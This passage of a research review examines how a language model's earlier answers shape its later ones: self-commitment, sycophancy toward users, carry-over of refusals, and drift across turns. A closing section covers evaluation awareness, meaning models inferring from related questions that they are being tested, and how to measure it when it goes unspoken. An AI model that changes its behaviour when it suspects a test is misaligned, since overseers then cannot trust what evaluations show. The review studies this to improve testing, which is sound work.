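The first answer often shifted the second in the opposite direction. This negative coupling appeared in more than half of the pairs for 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. In all three base models, most pairs had a positive coupling.

Some negative couplings are sensible, since a person who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But someone who says that most politicians are honest would normally also call them trustworthy. Armstrong did not check each coupling against what the questions mean, so the share of negative couplings is not a measure of mistakes.

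To see why the sign varied, Armstrong moved the model's internal state a fixed distance towards "Yes" along the shared direction and measured the effect on the second answer. The effect depended mainly on the second question. In the three base models, the move made a yes less likely for 0% to 21% of questions, compared with 14% to 49% in the instruction-tuned versions of those models and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Kang tested. The first answer leaves a similar internal record for every question, but the model uses that record differently depending on the later question.

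The system prompt can also change the sign of the coupling. Armstrong ran six models with two other system prompts. One kept the role of survey respondent but had the model mark statements true or false instead of answering questions. The other told the model that it was a helpful assistant. The table gives the percentage of pairs with a positive coupling.

| Model | Survey, yes or no | Survey, true or false | Assistant, yes or no |
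|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 18% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19% | 26% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 35% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B (compressed version) | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 33% | 46% |

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the system prompt from a survey respondent to an assistant turned a mostly negative effect into a mostly positive one. The ten internal components that contributed most to the coupling under the survey prompt reduced it under the assistant prompt. Kang saw a similar instability in this model: for one pair of questions, q went from −0.01 under a direct instruction to −1.00 under a survey persona. The other five models in Armstrong's test changed less. Still, a tester who has measured carry-over with one system prompt should measure it again before relying on the result with another.

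All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones, and those with a reasoning mode had it switched off. Armstrong also inserted the first answers, including some the models would almost never have given themselves. A model may react differently to an answer it produced after reasoning about the question.

### Runs of right and wrong answers

When a model answers several factual questions in one response, correct answers seem to lead to more correct answers, and errors to more errors. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics from Wikipedia. The models answered five factual questions on each topic, both separately and in one long response. In the long responses, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact to 30.1% on the fifth.

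Accuracy also varied with the preceding answers. It rose from 30% to 57% after a run of four correct facts and fell from 45% to 24% after a run of three errors. The researchers conclude that correct answers lead to more correct answers, and errors to more errors. But the pattern could also reflect how well the model knew each topic. Half of the topics were among the most-viewed pages the researchers collected and half were among the least-viewed, so a model that has just given four correct answers is probably dealing with a topic it knows well.

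To see how much this could explain, suppose a model gets each fact right 60% of the time on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects the next. The table compares the resulting pattern with the reported one.

| Answers just before | Reported accuracy on the next fact | Example with no momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Four correct in a row | 57% | 60% |
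| Last answer correct | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong in a row | 24% | 24% |

The example reproduces the pattern almost exactly. After four correct answers, the topic has a 99% chance of being an easy one, so the next answer is likely to be correct too. Real momentum may still exist, but these figures are weak evidence for it. A stronger test would use the separate answers the researchers had already collected. If facts that follow four correct answers are also easier when asked alone, the topic explains at least part of the apparent momentum. Forcing the earlier answers to be right or wrong would test the effect directly.

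### Refusals and other habits

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for similar persistence in wrong answers, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user). They ran 100 conversations for each combination of three open-weights models and six datasets, placing questions on similar subjects next to each other.

Their measure adds two probabilities: the chance that a behaviour occurs if it occurred in the previous turn, and the chance that it does not occur if it did not occur then. If a model refuses 70% of requests regardless of the history, the total is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A total above 1 means the behaviour tends to persist. The average was 1.31, and refusal had the highest totals. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after complying, for a total of 1.57.

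Similar requests would produce some of this pattern even without carry-over. If neighbouring requests both concern weapons, a model may refuse each one because it is dangerous. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, the persistence faded. They take this as a sign that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation, but shuffling also separates requests that a model would have refused anyway.

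They therefore ran a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing its behaviour on the same question after different histories. The test used questions that had received both kinds of response. The totals ranged from about 1.03 for one set of factual questions to 1.20 for one set of sycophancy questions. For the two refusal datasets, they were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 across the three models in the main experiment. Some carry-over remains when the question is held constant, but it seems to be much smaller than the main experiment suggests.

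Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, on factual questions and sycophancy. The totals ranged from 0.99 to 1.40. Neither test held the question constant, so the higher totals are ambiguous in the same way.

Earlier turns can also affect later answers even when the earlier content is irrelevant. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, gave six models difficult science questions after long histories of other material. Gemini Flash, a now outdated Google model, answered 47.6% correctly with no history. After about 64,000 tokens of questions and answers on subjects such as law and history, its accuracy fell to 12.8% when the instructions appeared only at the start. Repeating the instructions before the science question raised accuracy to 43.8%, so much of the drop came from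 the position of the instructions rather than the earlier answers. Repeating the instructions with every question would help testers studying self-commitment avoid mistaking this effect for the influence of an earlier answer.

### When an earlier answer should matter

Carry-over is not always a fault. A new poll from the user is a good reason to change a forecast, but the model's own earlier forecast is not. It came from the same weights and the same information that the model still has, so it is not new evidence about who will win. (If the model searched the web or worked through a long calculation before answering, the written record of that work can be useful, but the final answer adds nothing to it.)

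However, an earlier answer can contain information about who is speaking. Armstrong's survey prompt asked for a randomly selected adult without saying which one. Suppose that when asked whether a profession is honest, half of adults are trusting and say yes with probability 0.8, while the other half say yes with probability 0.2. Before the first answer, the chance of a yes is 0.5. After a yes about politicians, the speaker has an 80% chance of being a trusting adult, so the chance of a yes about lawyers rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. After a no, it falls to 0.32. An accurate simulation of this population would therefore have a coupling of about 1.5, not zero.

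What counts as a reasonable change depends on what the earlier turn adds.

| Earlier turn | What it adds | Reasonable effect on a later answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user reports a new poll that is bad for X | Evidence about the election | The forecast for X falls |
| The model gives X a 0.62 chance of winning | A number that later answers should fit, but no new evidence | "Someone other than X" gets 0.38, unless the model corrects the first forecast |
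| A simulated voter says that X is honest | Information about the voter | The voter is more likely to support X |
| The model says that chess is a sport | Nothing relevant to the election | The forecast for X stays the same |

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Armstrong found that 88% of all pairs had a negative coupling under the survey prompt, compared with 19% under the assistant prompt. The idea that the model infers a persona from the first answer does not easily explain these results. The survey prompt left the speaker's identity open, so the model should have been more likely to infer a consistent set of opinions from that answer. That should produce positive couplings on questions where one kind of person would say yes to both, such as whether politicians are honest and whether they are trustworthy.

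A tester can check the explanation by describing the persona in the system prompt. In the example above, once the prompt says that the speaker is a trusting adult, the chance of a yes about lawyers is 0.8 whatever the speaker said about politicians, so the coupling should fall to zero. If the coupling stays at 1.5, the model is using the first answer for more than working out who is speaking.

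## Whether a model defends its own earlier answer

In a conversation, a model may also have to return to a question it has already answered, or to something it wrote earlier. Armstrong's experiments did not cover this case. Suppose a model has said that X will win, and the user asks again or tells it to check its reasoning. The model may give the same answer because the evidence still supports it, or only because that answer is already in the conversation.

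### Deferring to the user and deferring to itself

If the user says "I think X will lose" and the model lowers its forecast without any new evidence, it is deferring to the user, which is ordinary sycophancy. A model can also defer to its own earlier answer, which is called self-commitment. For example, it might repeat a forecast of 0.62 because it gave that number earlier, although it would give 0.50 in a fresh context.

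A challenge such as "Are you sure?" tests for sycophancy and self-commitment at once. The user's doubt pushes a sycophantic model to change its answer, while the first answer, still in view, pushes a self-committed model to keep it. A model that keeps its answer may therefore have neither tendency, or strong forms of both that cancel out. A changed answer is just as ambiguous, because the model may have given in to the user, found a real mistake on its second attempt, or varied at random.

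To tell these apart, a tester has to independently vary the challenge and whether the model can see its first answer. That is impossible with people, but psychologists and economists have found other ways to study the wish to appear consistent.

### People who want to look consistent

In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) had 95 students read about a horrible murder and asked whether they would approve of imprisoning the murderer for life, with no release. Of the 48 students who answered only this question, 44 (92%) approved. The other 47 were first asked whether everybody, even a dangerous criminal, deserves a second chance, and 26 of them agreed. The researchers collected these answers before handing out the question about the murderer, and only 32 of the 47 (68%) then approved of life imprisonment.

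Falk and Zimmermann attribute the drop to a desire to be consistent with the first answer. *A Taste for Consistency and Survey Response Behavior* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2013) reports similar effects in three surveys. But as with the Gallup poll, the first question may have had an effect of its own. It brings up an argument for releasing prisoners, which might have made some students more lenient even if they had not answered the question.

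Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of having given an answer. In it, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. One group first wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, while the other only looked at the bowl for about as long. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615, and gave a final estimate. On average, the final estimates of the students who had already committed to a number were 464 peas further from 2,615 than the other group's, and 512 further from the true number. The groups were small, and the difference in distance from 2,615 was only marginally significant in one of two statistical tests.

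Falk and Zimmermann explain such behaviour with a model in which consistency is a sign of competence. Some people know the right answer and never need to change it, while others are unsure and may receive conflicting evidence. Changing an answer therefore marks someone as unsure. Suppose a person has publicly said that X will win, and new evidence lowers the probability they privately give this to l, which is at most 0.5. They will still say X if

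αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

where α is the share of people who know the answer and β is how much this person cares about looking like one of them. The left side is the gain in reputation from sticking with X. The right side is the expected cost, if being right is worth 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the gain is 0.3. The person will stick with X if l is 0.4, which costs 0.2, but will switch if l is 0.3, which costs 0.4.

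A third experiment shows that consistency can become weaker evidence of accuracy when people have a reason to appear consistent. Students estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. When the researchers paid only for accuracy, the two estimates differed by 54 on average, and students whose estimates were closer together also tended to be more accurate. In another group, a second participant saw how far apart the two estimates were and used this to choose whom to hire for a further task. The average difference in that group was 17, and consistency had no significant relationship with accuracy. Students who were bad at the task could look consistent by giving similar numbers twice, and a model that can read its first answer can do the same.

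### Showing or hiding a model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran an experiment that is impossible with people. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the exchange, showing either Gemma's answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt also described advice from a fictitious second model and gave that model's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, chose the other option, or had its answer replaced by "xx". Gemma then made a final choice. It answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

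The table gives the share of answers that changed. The paper does not report the figure for no advice with the first answer hidden, but it can be calculated from the averages.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No answer given | About 12% | 0% |
| Same answer | Near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The middle row, where Gemma received no advice, is the simplest test of whether it sticks to its first answer. When that answer was hidden, Gemma changed its choice about one time in eight, because of random variation and small differences in the prompt. It never changed its choice when it could see the answer. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer was not new evidence.

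Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that X will win, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says that X will lose. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the forecaster should still favour X. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, on average. A shift that large would take the forecaster from 0.80 to 0.37 and reverse the forecast. Supporting advice, by contrast, moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Gemma even followed advisers that were no better than a coin toss. If its initial confidence was below 0.77, it switched more than half the time when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed.

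After allowing for the boost in confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that models shown their first answer still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight. The 39.2% in the table therefore combines two errors that work in opposite directions, and a tester who saw only that figure would underestimate both.

The researchers argue that sycophancy alone can't explain these results. They expect a sycophantic model to overweight both agreement and disagreement, but Gemma overweighted only disagreement. This argument depends on how one defines sycophancy, since a model could easily learn to give way to criticism without learning to overvalue praise. Their stronger argument is that deference to other people's views does not explain why a model is less likely to change its answer when it can see that answer.

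They also tested three simpler explanations for the stubbornness:

- **Copying.** The model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. It was therefore reading the question again, although it left the wrong answer in place in about a quarter of cases.
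- **Text in the prompt outweighing knowledge from training.** The researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the first answer no longer had this advantage. The model still changed its mind less often when it could see its answer (17.2% against 33.2%).
- **Anchoring on any earlier answer.** When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, showing it made no significant difference (33.2% shown, 31.3% hidden).

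The last result suggests that the effect depends on the model treating the answer as its own. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also kept their answers more often when they could see them. All the models in the study are now well behind the best current models.

The experiment is the nearest thing to a controlled version of "Are you sure?", but the disagreement came from a supposed fellow model instead of the user, and it included a specific answer and an accuracy figure. "Are you sure?" includes no alternative answer or accuracy figure, so a model has less reason to change its answer, but its training may have made it respond more strongly to a user's displeasure. The 39.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often models give in to that question.

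### Mistakes in the model's own text

Self-commitment also matters when a tester asks a model to look for errors. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) documents a "self-correction blind spot", in which models correct errors from an outside source but fail to correct identical errors in their own output. Because the errors are identical, their difficulty can't explain the difference. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Self-Attribution Bias* and find that models tend to rate an output more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn than when it appears in a fresh context.

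A tester might show a model two of its own election forecasts, a 0.62 probability that X wins and a 0.50 probability that someone else does, and ask whether they conflict. The model may be less likely to report a conflict if the forecasts are in its own earlier turns than if the tester pastes them into a user message in a fresh context. Failing to report the conflict in the first case would not show that the model is unable to detect it.

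### Early guesses that distort the final answer

The earlier answers in these experiments were complete attempts at a question, but in ordinary conversations a model often replies before it has all the information. These early replies can introduce unsupported assumptions that later distort the final answer, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call "self-anchored drift" in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*.

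Suppose a user tells a model that a poll has X ahead by ten points, and the model estimates X's chance of winning at 0.85. The user then adds that the poll covered only X's home town. A model that received both facts at once might estimate 0.50, but one that has already written 0.85 may lower its estimate only to 0.70.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect by giving the model maths problems in three forms: the complete problem, the same information in pieces within one message, and one piece per turn with the model's replies in between. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

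| Model | Complete problem | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 87.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.0 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 71.0 | 46.5 |

Breaking up the problem lowered scores by at most about 3 points. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered them by another 21 to 25, even though the model had all the same facts by the end. To check whether the model's own replies caused this further drop, Lin and colleagues replaced each reply with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length and left the user's messages unchanged. Qwen3-8B's predictions for the final answer then moved closer to those it made from the complete problem.

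They also inserted a wrong number into conversations that contained the complete problem. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when the number came in a wrong solution in the model's own turn, and to 63.1% when it came as a hint from the user. Lin and colleagues point out that the two insertions had different formats, so the test does not compare trust in the two roles. A worked solution is more persuasive than a bare hint, whoever wrote it, so a fair test would put exactly the same words in each role.

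Instructions helped only a little. In the one-piece-per-turn version, a prompt based on resetting before the final answer raised accuracy from 65.9% to 72.8%, and one based on waiting for all the information raised it to 67.0%. Accuracy rose more, to 82.5%, when Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B so that its predictions at the end of a conversation matched those of an untrained copy that had read the complete problem. The inserted wrong numbers then had almost no effect, whichever role they came from. Training can therefore remove at least part of self-anchored drift, and the size of the drift in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

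### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies can mislead it, removing them might help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real chatbot conversations. They replaced every earlier reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]", kept all the user's messages, and had four models answer the next message. They then used GPT-5 to compare each answer with one based on the full history.

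Removing the model's earlier replies often did little harm. The answers stayed on topic about as well as before, and their quality fell only modestly. One reason is that 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own. Others gave instructions clear enough for the model to start again from the user's messages alone. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text, because models given the full text tended to rehash it.

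Some user messages depend on the model's earlier replies. In one conversation, the user asked for citations and then complained that "the second one" was not working. A model that can't see its earlier list of citations can't identify which one the user means. Deleting the user's earlier messages along with the model's replies made the answers much worse.

In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original conversations, so the turns attributed to each model contained another system's words. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with each model's own replies, and found that removing them often made little difference to quality. On maths problems given one piece per turn, removing the replies recovered some of the lost accuracy, which fits Lin and colleagues' results with neutral acknowledgements.

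Huang and colleagues also looked for cases where an earlier reply had damaged a later one. In one example, a user received code for one method of plotting data and then asked for a different method, and the model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first. An AI judge found such damage in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2 (14%). For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new responses. The judge did not find the problem in any of the new responses.

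They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than the length of the context. This is plausible, but the test was almost certain to support it. A model can't carry over a false claim from a reply that has been removed from the context, so the judge had few errors of that kind to find. A long history could still lower quality in other ways.

In one response in this test, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" after reading the unrelated text in its own turns. It treated the text as its own even though it could tell that something was wrong with it, which suggests that a forced answer can be used in place of a real one.

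### Repetition without commitment

A model may repeat its earlier words because they are in the context, regardless of who wrote them. Language models give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in the context, even irrelevant ones, an effect called contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that this also applies to whole sentences, including false ones. If the prompt contains "Paris is part of France", that sentence becomes a more likely reply to "Which country is Tokyo in?"

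In one condition, Liu and Chu asked six models a factual question, then asked it again with each model's own answer placed before it. If entrainment simply made models repeat themselves, accuracy would have stayed the same. It stayed within about 4 percentage points for five models, but fell from 80.8% to 53.2% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers scored replies by looking for the correct words, so part of this fall may come from replies such as "Yes, that's right", which confirm the answer without repeating it.

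On questions about values, the models usually stayed on the same side after seeing their own answer. They stayed 94.4% of the time on average when their first answer was closer to a statement supporting the opinion, and 79.1% of the time when it was closer to an opposing statement. Gemma was again the exception, keeping its opposing answers only 52.8% of the time.

Having its own answer in the context is therefore not enough to make a model stick to it. Liu and Chu presented the text as plain context before the question, not as an earlier turn, so the models had no sign that it was theirs. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models no longer stuck to an answer when the prompt attributed it to another model. But their test was not well suited to detecting entrainment, because the answers were the letters "a" and "b", which both appeared in every question.

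The two causes are easier to separate when answers are longer. A tester can put the same sentence in the model's own turn in one set of conversations and in a user's message in another. Entrainment should make repetition more likely in both sets, while self-commitment should add to this effect only when the sentence is in the model's turn. Testers can also intervene directly in open-weights models. Liu and Chu switched off 2% to 4% of the attention heads (the components that pass information from one part of the text to another), which cut entrainment roughly in half with little loss of accuracy.

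### Retests in the same session

Asking the same question twice is a standard way to measure whether someone's answers are stable. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) did this with AI personas, which are models set up to play a particular person. An AI interviewer asked ten background questions, such as year of birth and number of children, followed by 40 questions that built on the persona's answers. It then repeated the first ten with the whole conversation still in the persona's context. In a further test, the researchers asked the ten questions in a new session.

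The table shows the average share of background answers that agreed with the original ones, with ten personas in each group. For comparison, 63 people who took the same interview scored 0.94 on the same-session retest.

| Persona group | Same session | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 |
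| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The top three groups did better in the same session, which is what one would expect if they were reading their earlier answers. Suppose a persona copies its earlier answer with probability c, and otherwise answers as it would in a new session, where its answers agree with probability s. Its same-session score will be

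c + (1 − c) × s

For Descriptive Persona, the new-session score s is 0.82 and the same-session score is 0.98, so the copying rate c is about 0.89. With that much copying, a persona that gave the same answer only half the time in new sessions would still score 0.94 in the same session, which is the human average. Most of that score would come from repeating answers found in the transcript, so it would not be evidence that the persona has a settled biography.

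Kumaran and colleagues' results also show how retesting in the same session can mislead. Gemma changed about one answer in eight when it couldn't see its earlier answer, but it would have appeared perfectly stable in a same-session retest without advice.

The formula fails for the other five groups, whose scores were lower in the same session. The differences for DeepPersona and Human Simulacra are small compared with the variation between personas. The long interview evidently hurt OpenCharacter, whose score fell from 0.59 to 0.14. Kim and colleagues found that OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM often gave irrelevant replies, so a failed retest does not necessarily mean that the persona contradicted its earlier answer. Some people also lost points because the AI judge marked the reply "I already answered that" as inconsistent. Repeating a question may also suggest to a model that it is being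 tested.

A new session removes the transcript, but all ten background questions still share one conversation. A model that gives its persona a birth year of 1967 may then invent children and a career to match. To find out whether the model answers the question about children consistently, the tester has to ask it alone several times, each time in a fresh context with the same persona description.

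## How related questions can reveal that a model is being tested

A language model that is asked several related questions in one conversation might infer that it is being tested, just as someone who hears the same question twice in an interview may suspect that the interviewer is checking their answers. For example, few ordinary users would ask in one conversation whether X will win the election, whether someone other than X will win, and whether X will lose. If the model infers from these questions that it is being tested and adjusts its answers to suit a test, the tester learns how it behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves with ordinary users.

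A model could notice that the questions are related without suspecting a test, or suspect a test and still answer as usual, so researchers need separate evidence that it noticed the relation, suspected a test, and changed its answers. They call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

### Demand effects in people

Participants sometimes guess what a researcher hopes to find and change their behaviour as a result, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who sees both versions of a problem seems more likely to guess than someone who sees only one. Many researchers, including Tversky and Kahneman in their paper on the Linda problem, have therefore argued that within-subjects designs reveal the hypothesis. According to Lambdin and Shaffer, nobody had tested this claim before they did.

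The study used three well-known problems, each in two versions. In the first, students imagined a custody case between Parent A, who was average in every respect, and Parent B, who had a very close relationship with the child but travelled a lot for work. One version asked which parent should get custody, and the other asked which should be denied it. In an earlier study, people had tended to choose Parent B both times. The second problem was about an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. Students chose between a gamble and a safe programme, which one version described as saving 200 people and the other as leaving 400 to die. In the third, one of two lotteries was clearly better, but the second version hid this by merging some of the outcomes.

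| Problem and answer | All answers | First answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Custody: chose Parent A | 74% to award, 24% to deny | 73% to award, 23% to deny |
| Outbreak: chose the safe programme | 62% (lives saved), 34% (deaths) | 76% (lives saved), 27% (deaths) |
| Lotteries: chose the better one | 96% (clear), 33% (disguised) | 96% (clear), 39% (disguised) |

Both analyses show the same pattern. Most students chose the safe programme when the outbreak problem mentioned lives saved, and the gamble when it mentioned deaths. Most chose the better lottery when its advantage was clear, but not when it was disguised. In the custody problem, most favoured Parent A under both wordings, which did not match the earlier study.

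However, the figures for the outbreak problem hide some carry-over, as many students evidently stuck with their first choice when they saw the other version. The wording made a difference of 49 percentage points in first answers but only 28 points in all answers. Subtracting the first answers from the totals leaves a difference of only about 8 points in second answers (48% against 40%). In the custody and lottery problems, the results for second answers were much closer to those for first answers.

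In a second experiment, 72 students answered both versions of each problem and then wrote what they thought the researcher was trying to find out. Lambdin and Shaffer marked the guesses leniently. For the custody problem, a student only had to mention that the wording might affect the answer. Even so, only 7% guessed the hypothesis for the custody problem, 32% for the outbreak problem and 3% for the lottery problem.

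The students did understand the task. Lambdin and Shaffer included an easy example, in which a stranger asks the participant to buy a raffle ticket, either with no introduction or after giving them a free drink, and 88% of the students guessed the hypothesis. But they were poor judges of their own guesses. A quarter of them called the custody problem "completely transparent".

Experts did little better. Of 46 members of a professional society for research on judgement and decision making, 54% expected the custody problem to be completely transparent to students. Only 17% expected the same of the outbreak problem, which students found easiest to guess.

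These results count against the claim that showing people both versions usually reveals the hypothesis. But the samples were small, and the raffle example shows that some designs do reveal it. People can also change their answers without guessing the hypothesis correctly, because they may act on a wrong guess, or notice that two questions are equivalent and repeat their answer. The outbreak problem had both the most correct guesses and the clearest carry-over, but with only three problems this could be a coincidence.

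A language model may also recognise such problems more easily than students do, because its training data probably includes published descriptions of the classic experiments and their hypotheses.

### A personality survey in batches

The closest direct test on models is in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024), which had models rate themselves from 1 to 5 on 100 statements about the Big Five personality traits. Most people consider it desirable to score high on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and low on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions and stress. The study divided the statements into batches of 1 to 20 and put each batch in a fresh context, so models rated each statement in a separate context when the batch size was one, and several in the same context when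 it was larger.

GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the batches grew. The table's last column gives the change in standard deviations of human scores, a measure of how much people's scores differ.

| Trait | 1 statement per context | 20 statements per context | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
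| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 88% of it. Salecha and colleagues compared other models using batches of 1 and 10 questions. Scores changed by 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

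The researchers also checked whether models could recognise the survey. After seeing five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2, an older Google model, did so 55% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Salecha and colleagues link better recognition to larger changes in the answers. The link isn't consistent across models, since PaLM 2 recognised the survey more often than GPT-3.5 but changed its answers less.

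Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Even when it saw only one statement, its answers became more flattering, by about as much as when it saw five statements without being told about the survey. Knowing the statement's purpose was therefore enough to change GPT-4's answers.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the figures are not a good guide to how much newer models' answers would change. Testers could easily repeat the experiment on a current model.

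### Other reasons the number of questions might matter

A longer questionnaire could also change a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer that it is being tested. For example, the model might agree with more statements when it sees many at once. To check this, Salecha and colleagues reworded every statement in the negative, so that agreeing lowered the score for the trait. A model that tended to agree would then give less flattering answers for four of the five traits.

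GPT-4's answers still became more flattering, but by only 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 when all the statements were positive. If a tendency to agree raised the larger figure by as much as it lowered the smaller one, the change without that tendency would be their average, about 0.85. On that assumption, agreement explains some of the larger change but not most of it.

Another possibility is carry-over, in which a model that gives itself flattering ratings on the first few statements may continue to do so. Salecha and colleagues found that the order of the statements made little difference, but this does not exclude carry-over, because earlier ratings could make later ones more flattering whichever statements came first.

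GPT-4's answers to single statements suggest a third explanation. They were close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, for every trait except agreeableness. A model that reads one statement about its personality might choose a neutral answer because it has no obvious personality to report. With 20 statements, it might take on the role of someone filling in a survey, and people who fill in surveys tend to describe themselves favourably. The model would need to recognise the survey, but not to think that anyone was judging it. Telling the model that it was taking a personality survey could have the same effect, so the experiment that did this does not rule out this explanation.

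The experiments support the conclusion that GPT-4 answered differently when related statements in the same context gave it evidence that it was taking a personality survey. They don't establish that models try to impress an evaluator. A further experiment could keep the number of statements constant and vary whether they are obviously related.

### A pattern that Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed

A series of related turns can reveal a test in the same way as a batch of statements. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in 2025, gives an example from a test of political sycophancy. The "user" was an automated auditor, an AI system that plays different roles to look for bad behaviour in the model. It expressed a strong opinion and, after the model's balanced reply, immediately switched to the opposite one.

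After several such exchanges, the model objected that this was "the third time you've done this exact pattern". It wrote that people do not change their minds like this, because a real change of opinion involves new information or some expression of doubt. It then suggested that the user was testing it, perhaps by "checking whether I push back consistently".

In the remark, the model recognises a pattern, infers that it is being tested and makes a good guess at the test's purpose. If each opinion had appeared in a separate context, the model could not have seen that the user kept switching sides. But this is only one transcript, which Anthropic chose as an example, and Anthropic calls the test "somewhat clumsy". The model might not have become suspicious if the user had been more plausible and had talked about something else before returning to the subject.

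Such refusals or remarks appeared in about 13% of the auditor's transcripts. They were especially common in scenarios that were unusual or implausible by design, so the figure does not measure how often related questions reveal a test. In many cases, the model also seemed to suspect an adversarial user rather than a formal safety evaluation.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers have tried several ways of measuring evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them.

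| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether an interaction is a test | It may recognise the test only because of the question |
| Look for mentions of testing in its written reasoning | It may recognise a test without mentioning it |
| Look for signs of recognition in its internal activity | Researchers rarely know whether the model really recognised a particular test, so they cannot easily check the method |

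The first two methods can give different results. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when asked to distinguish evaluations from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models.

The institute found the reverse in Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Donnelly and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Someone who read only its written reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

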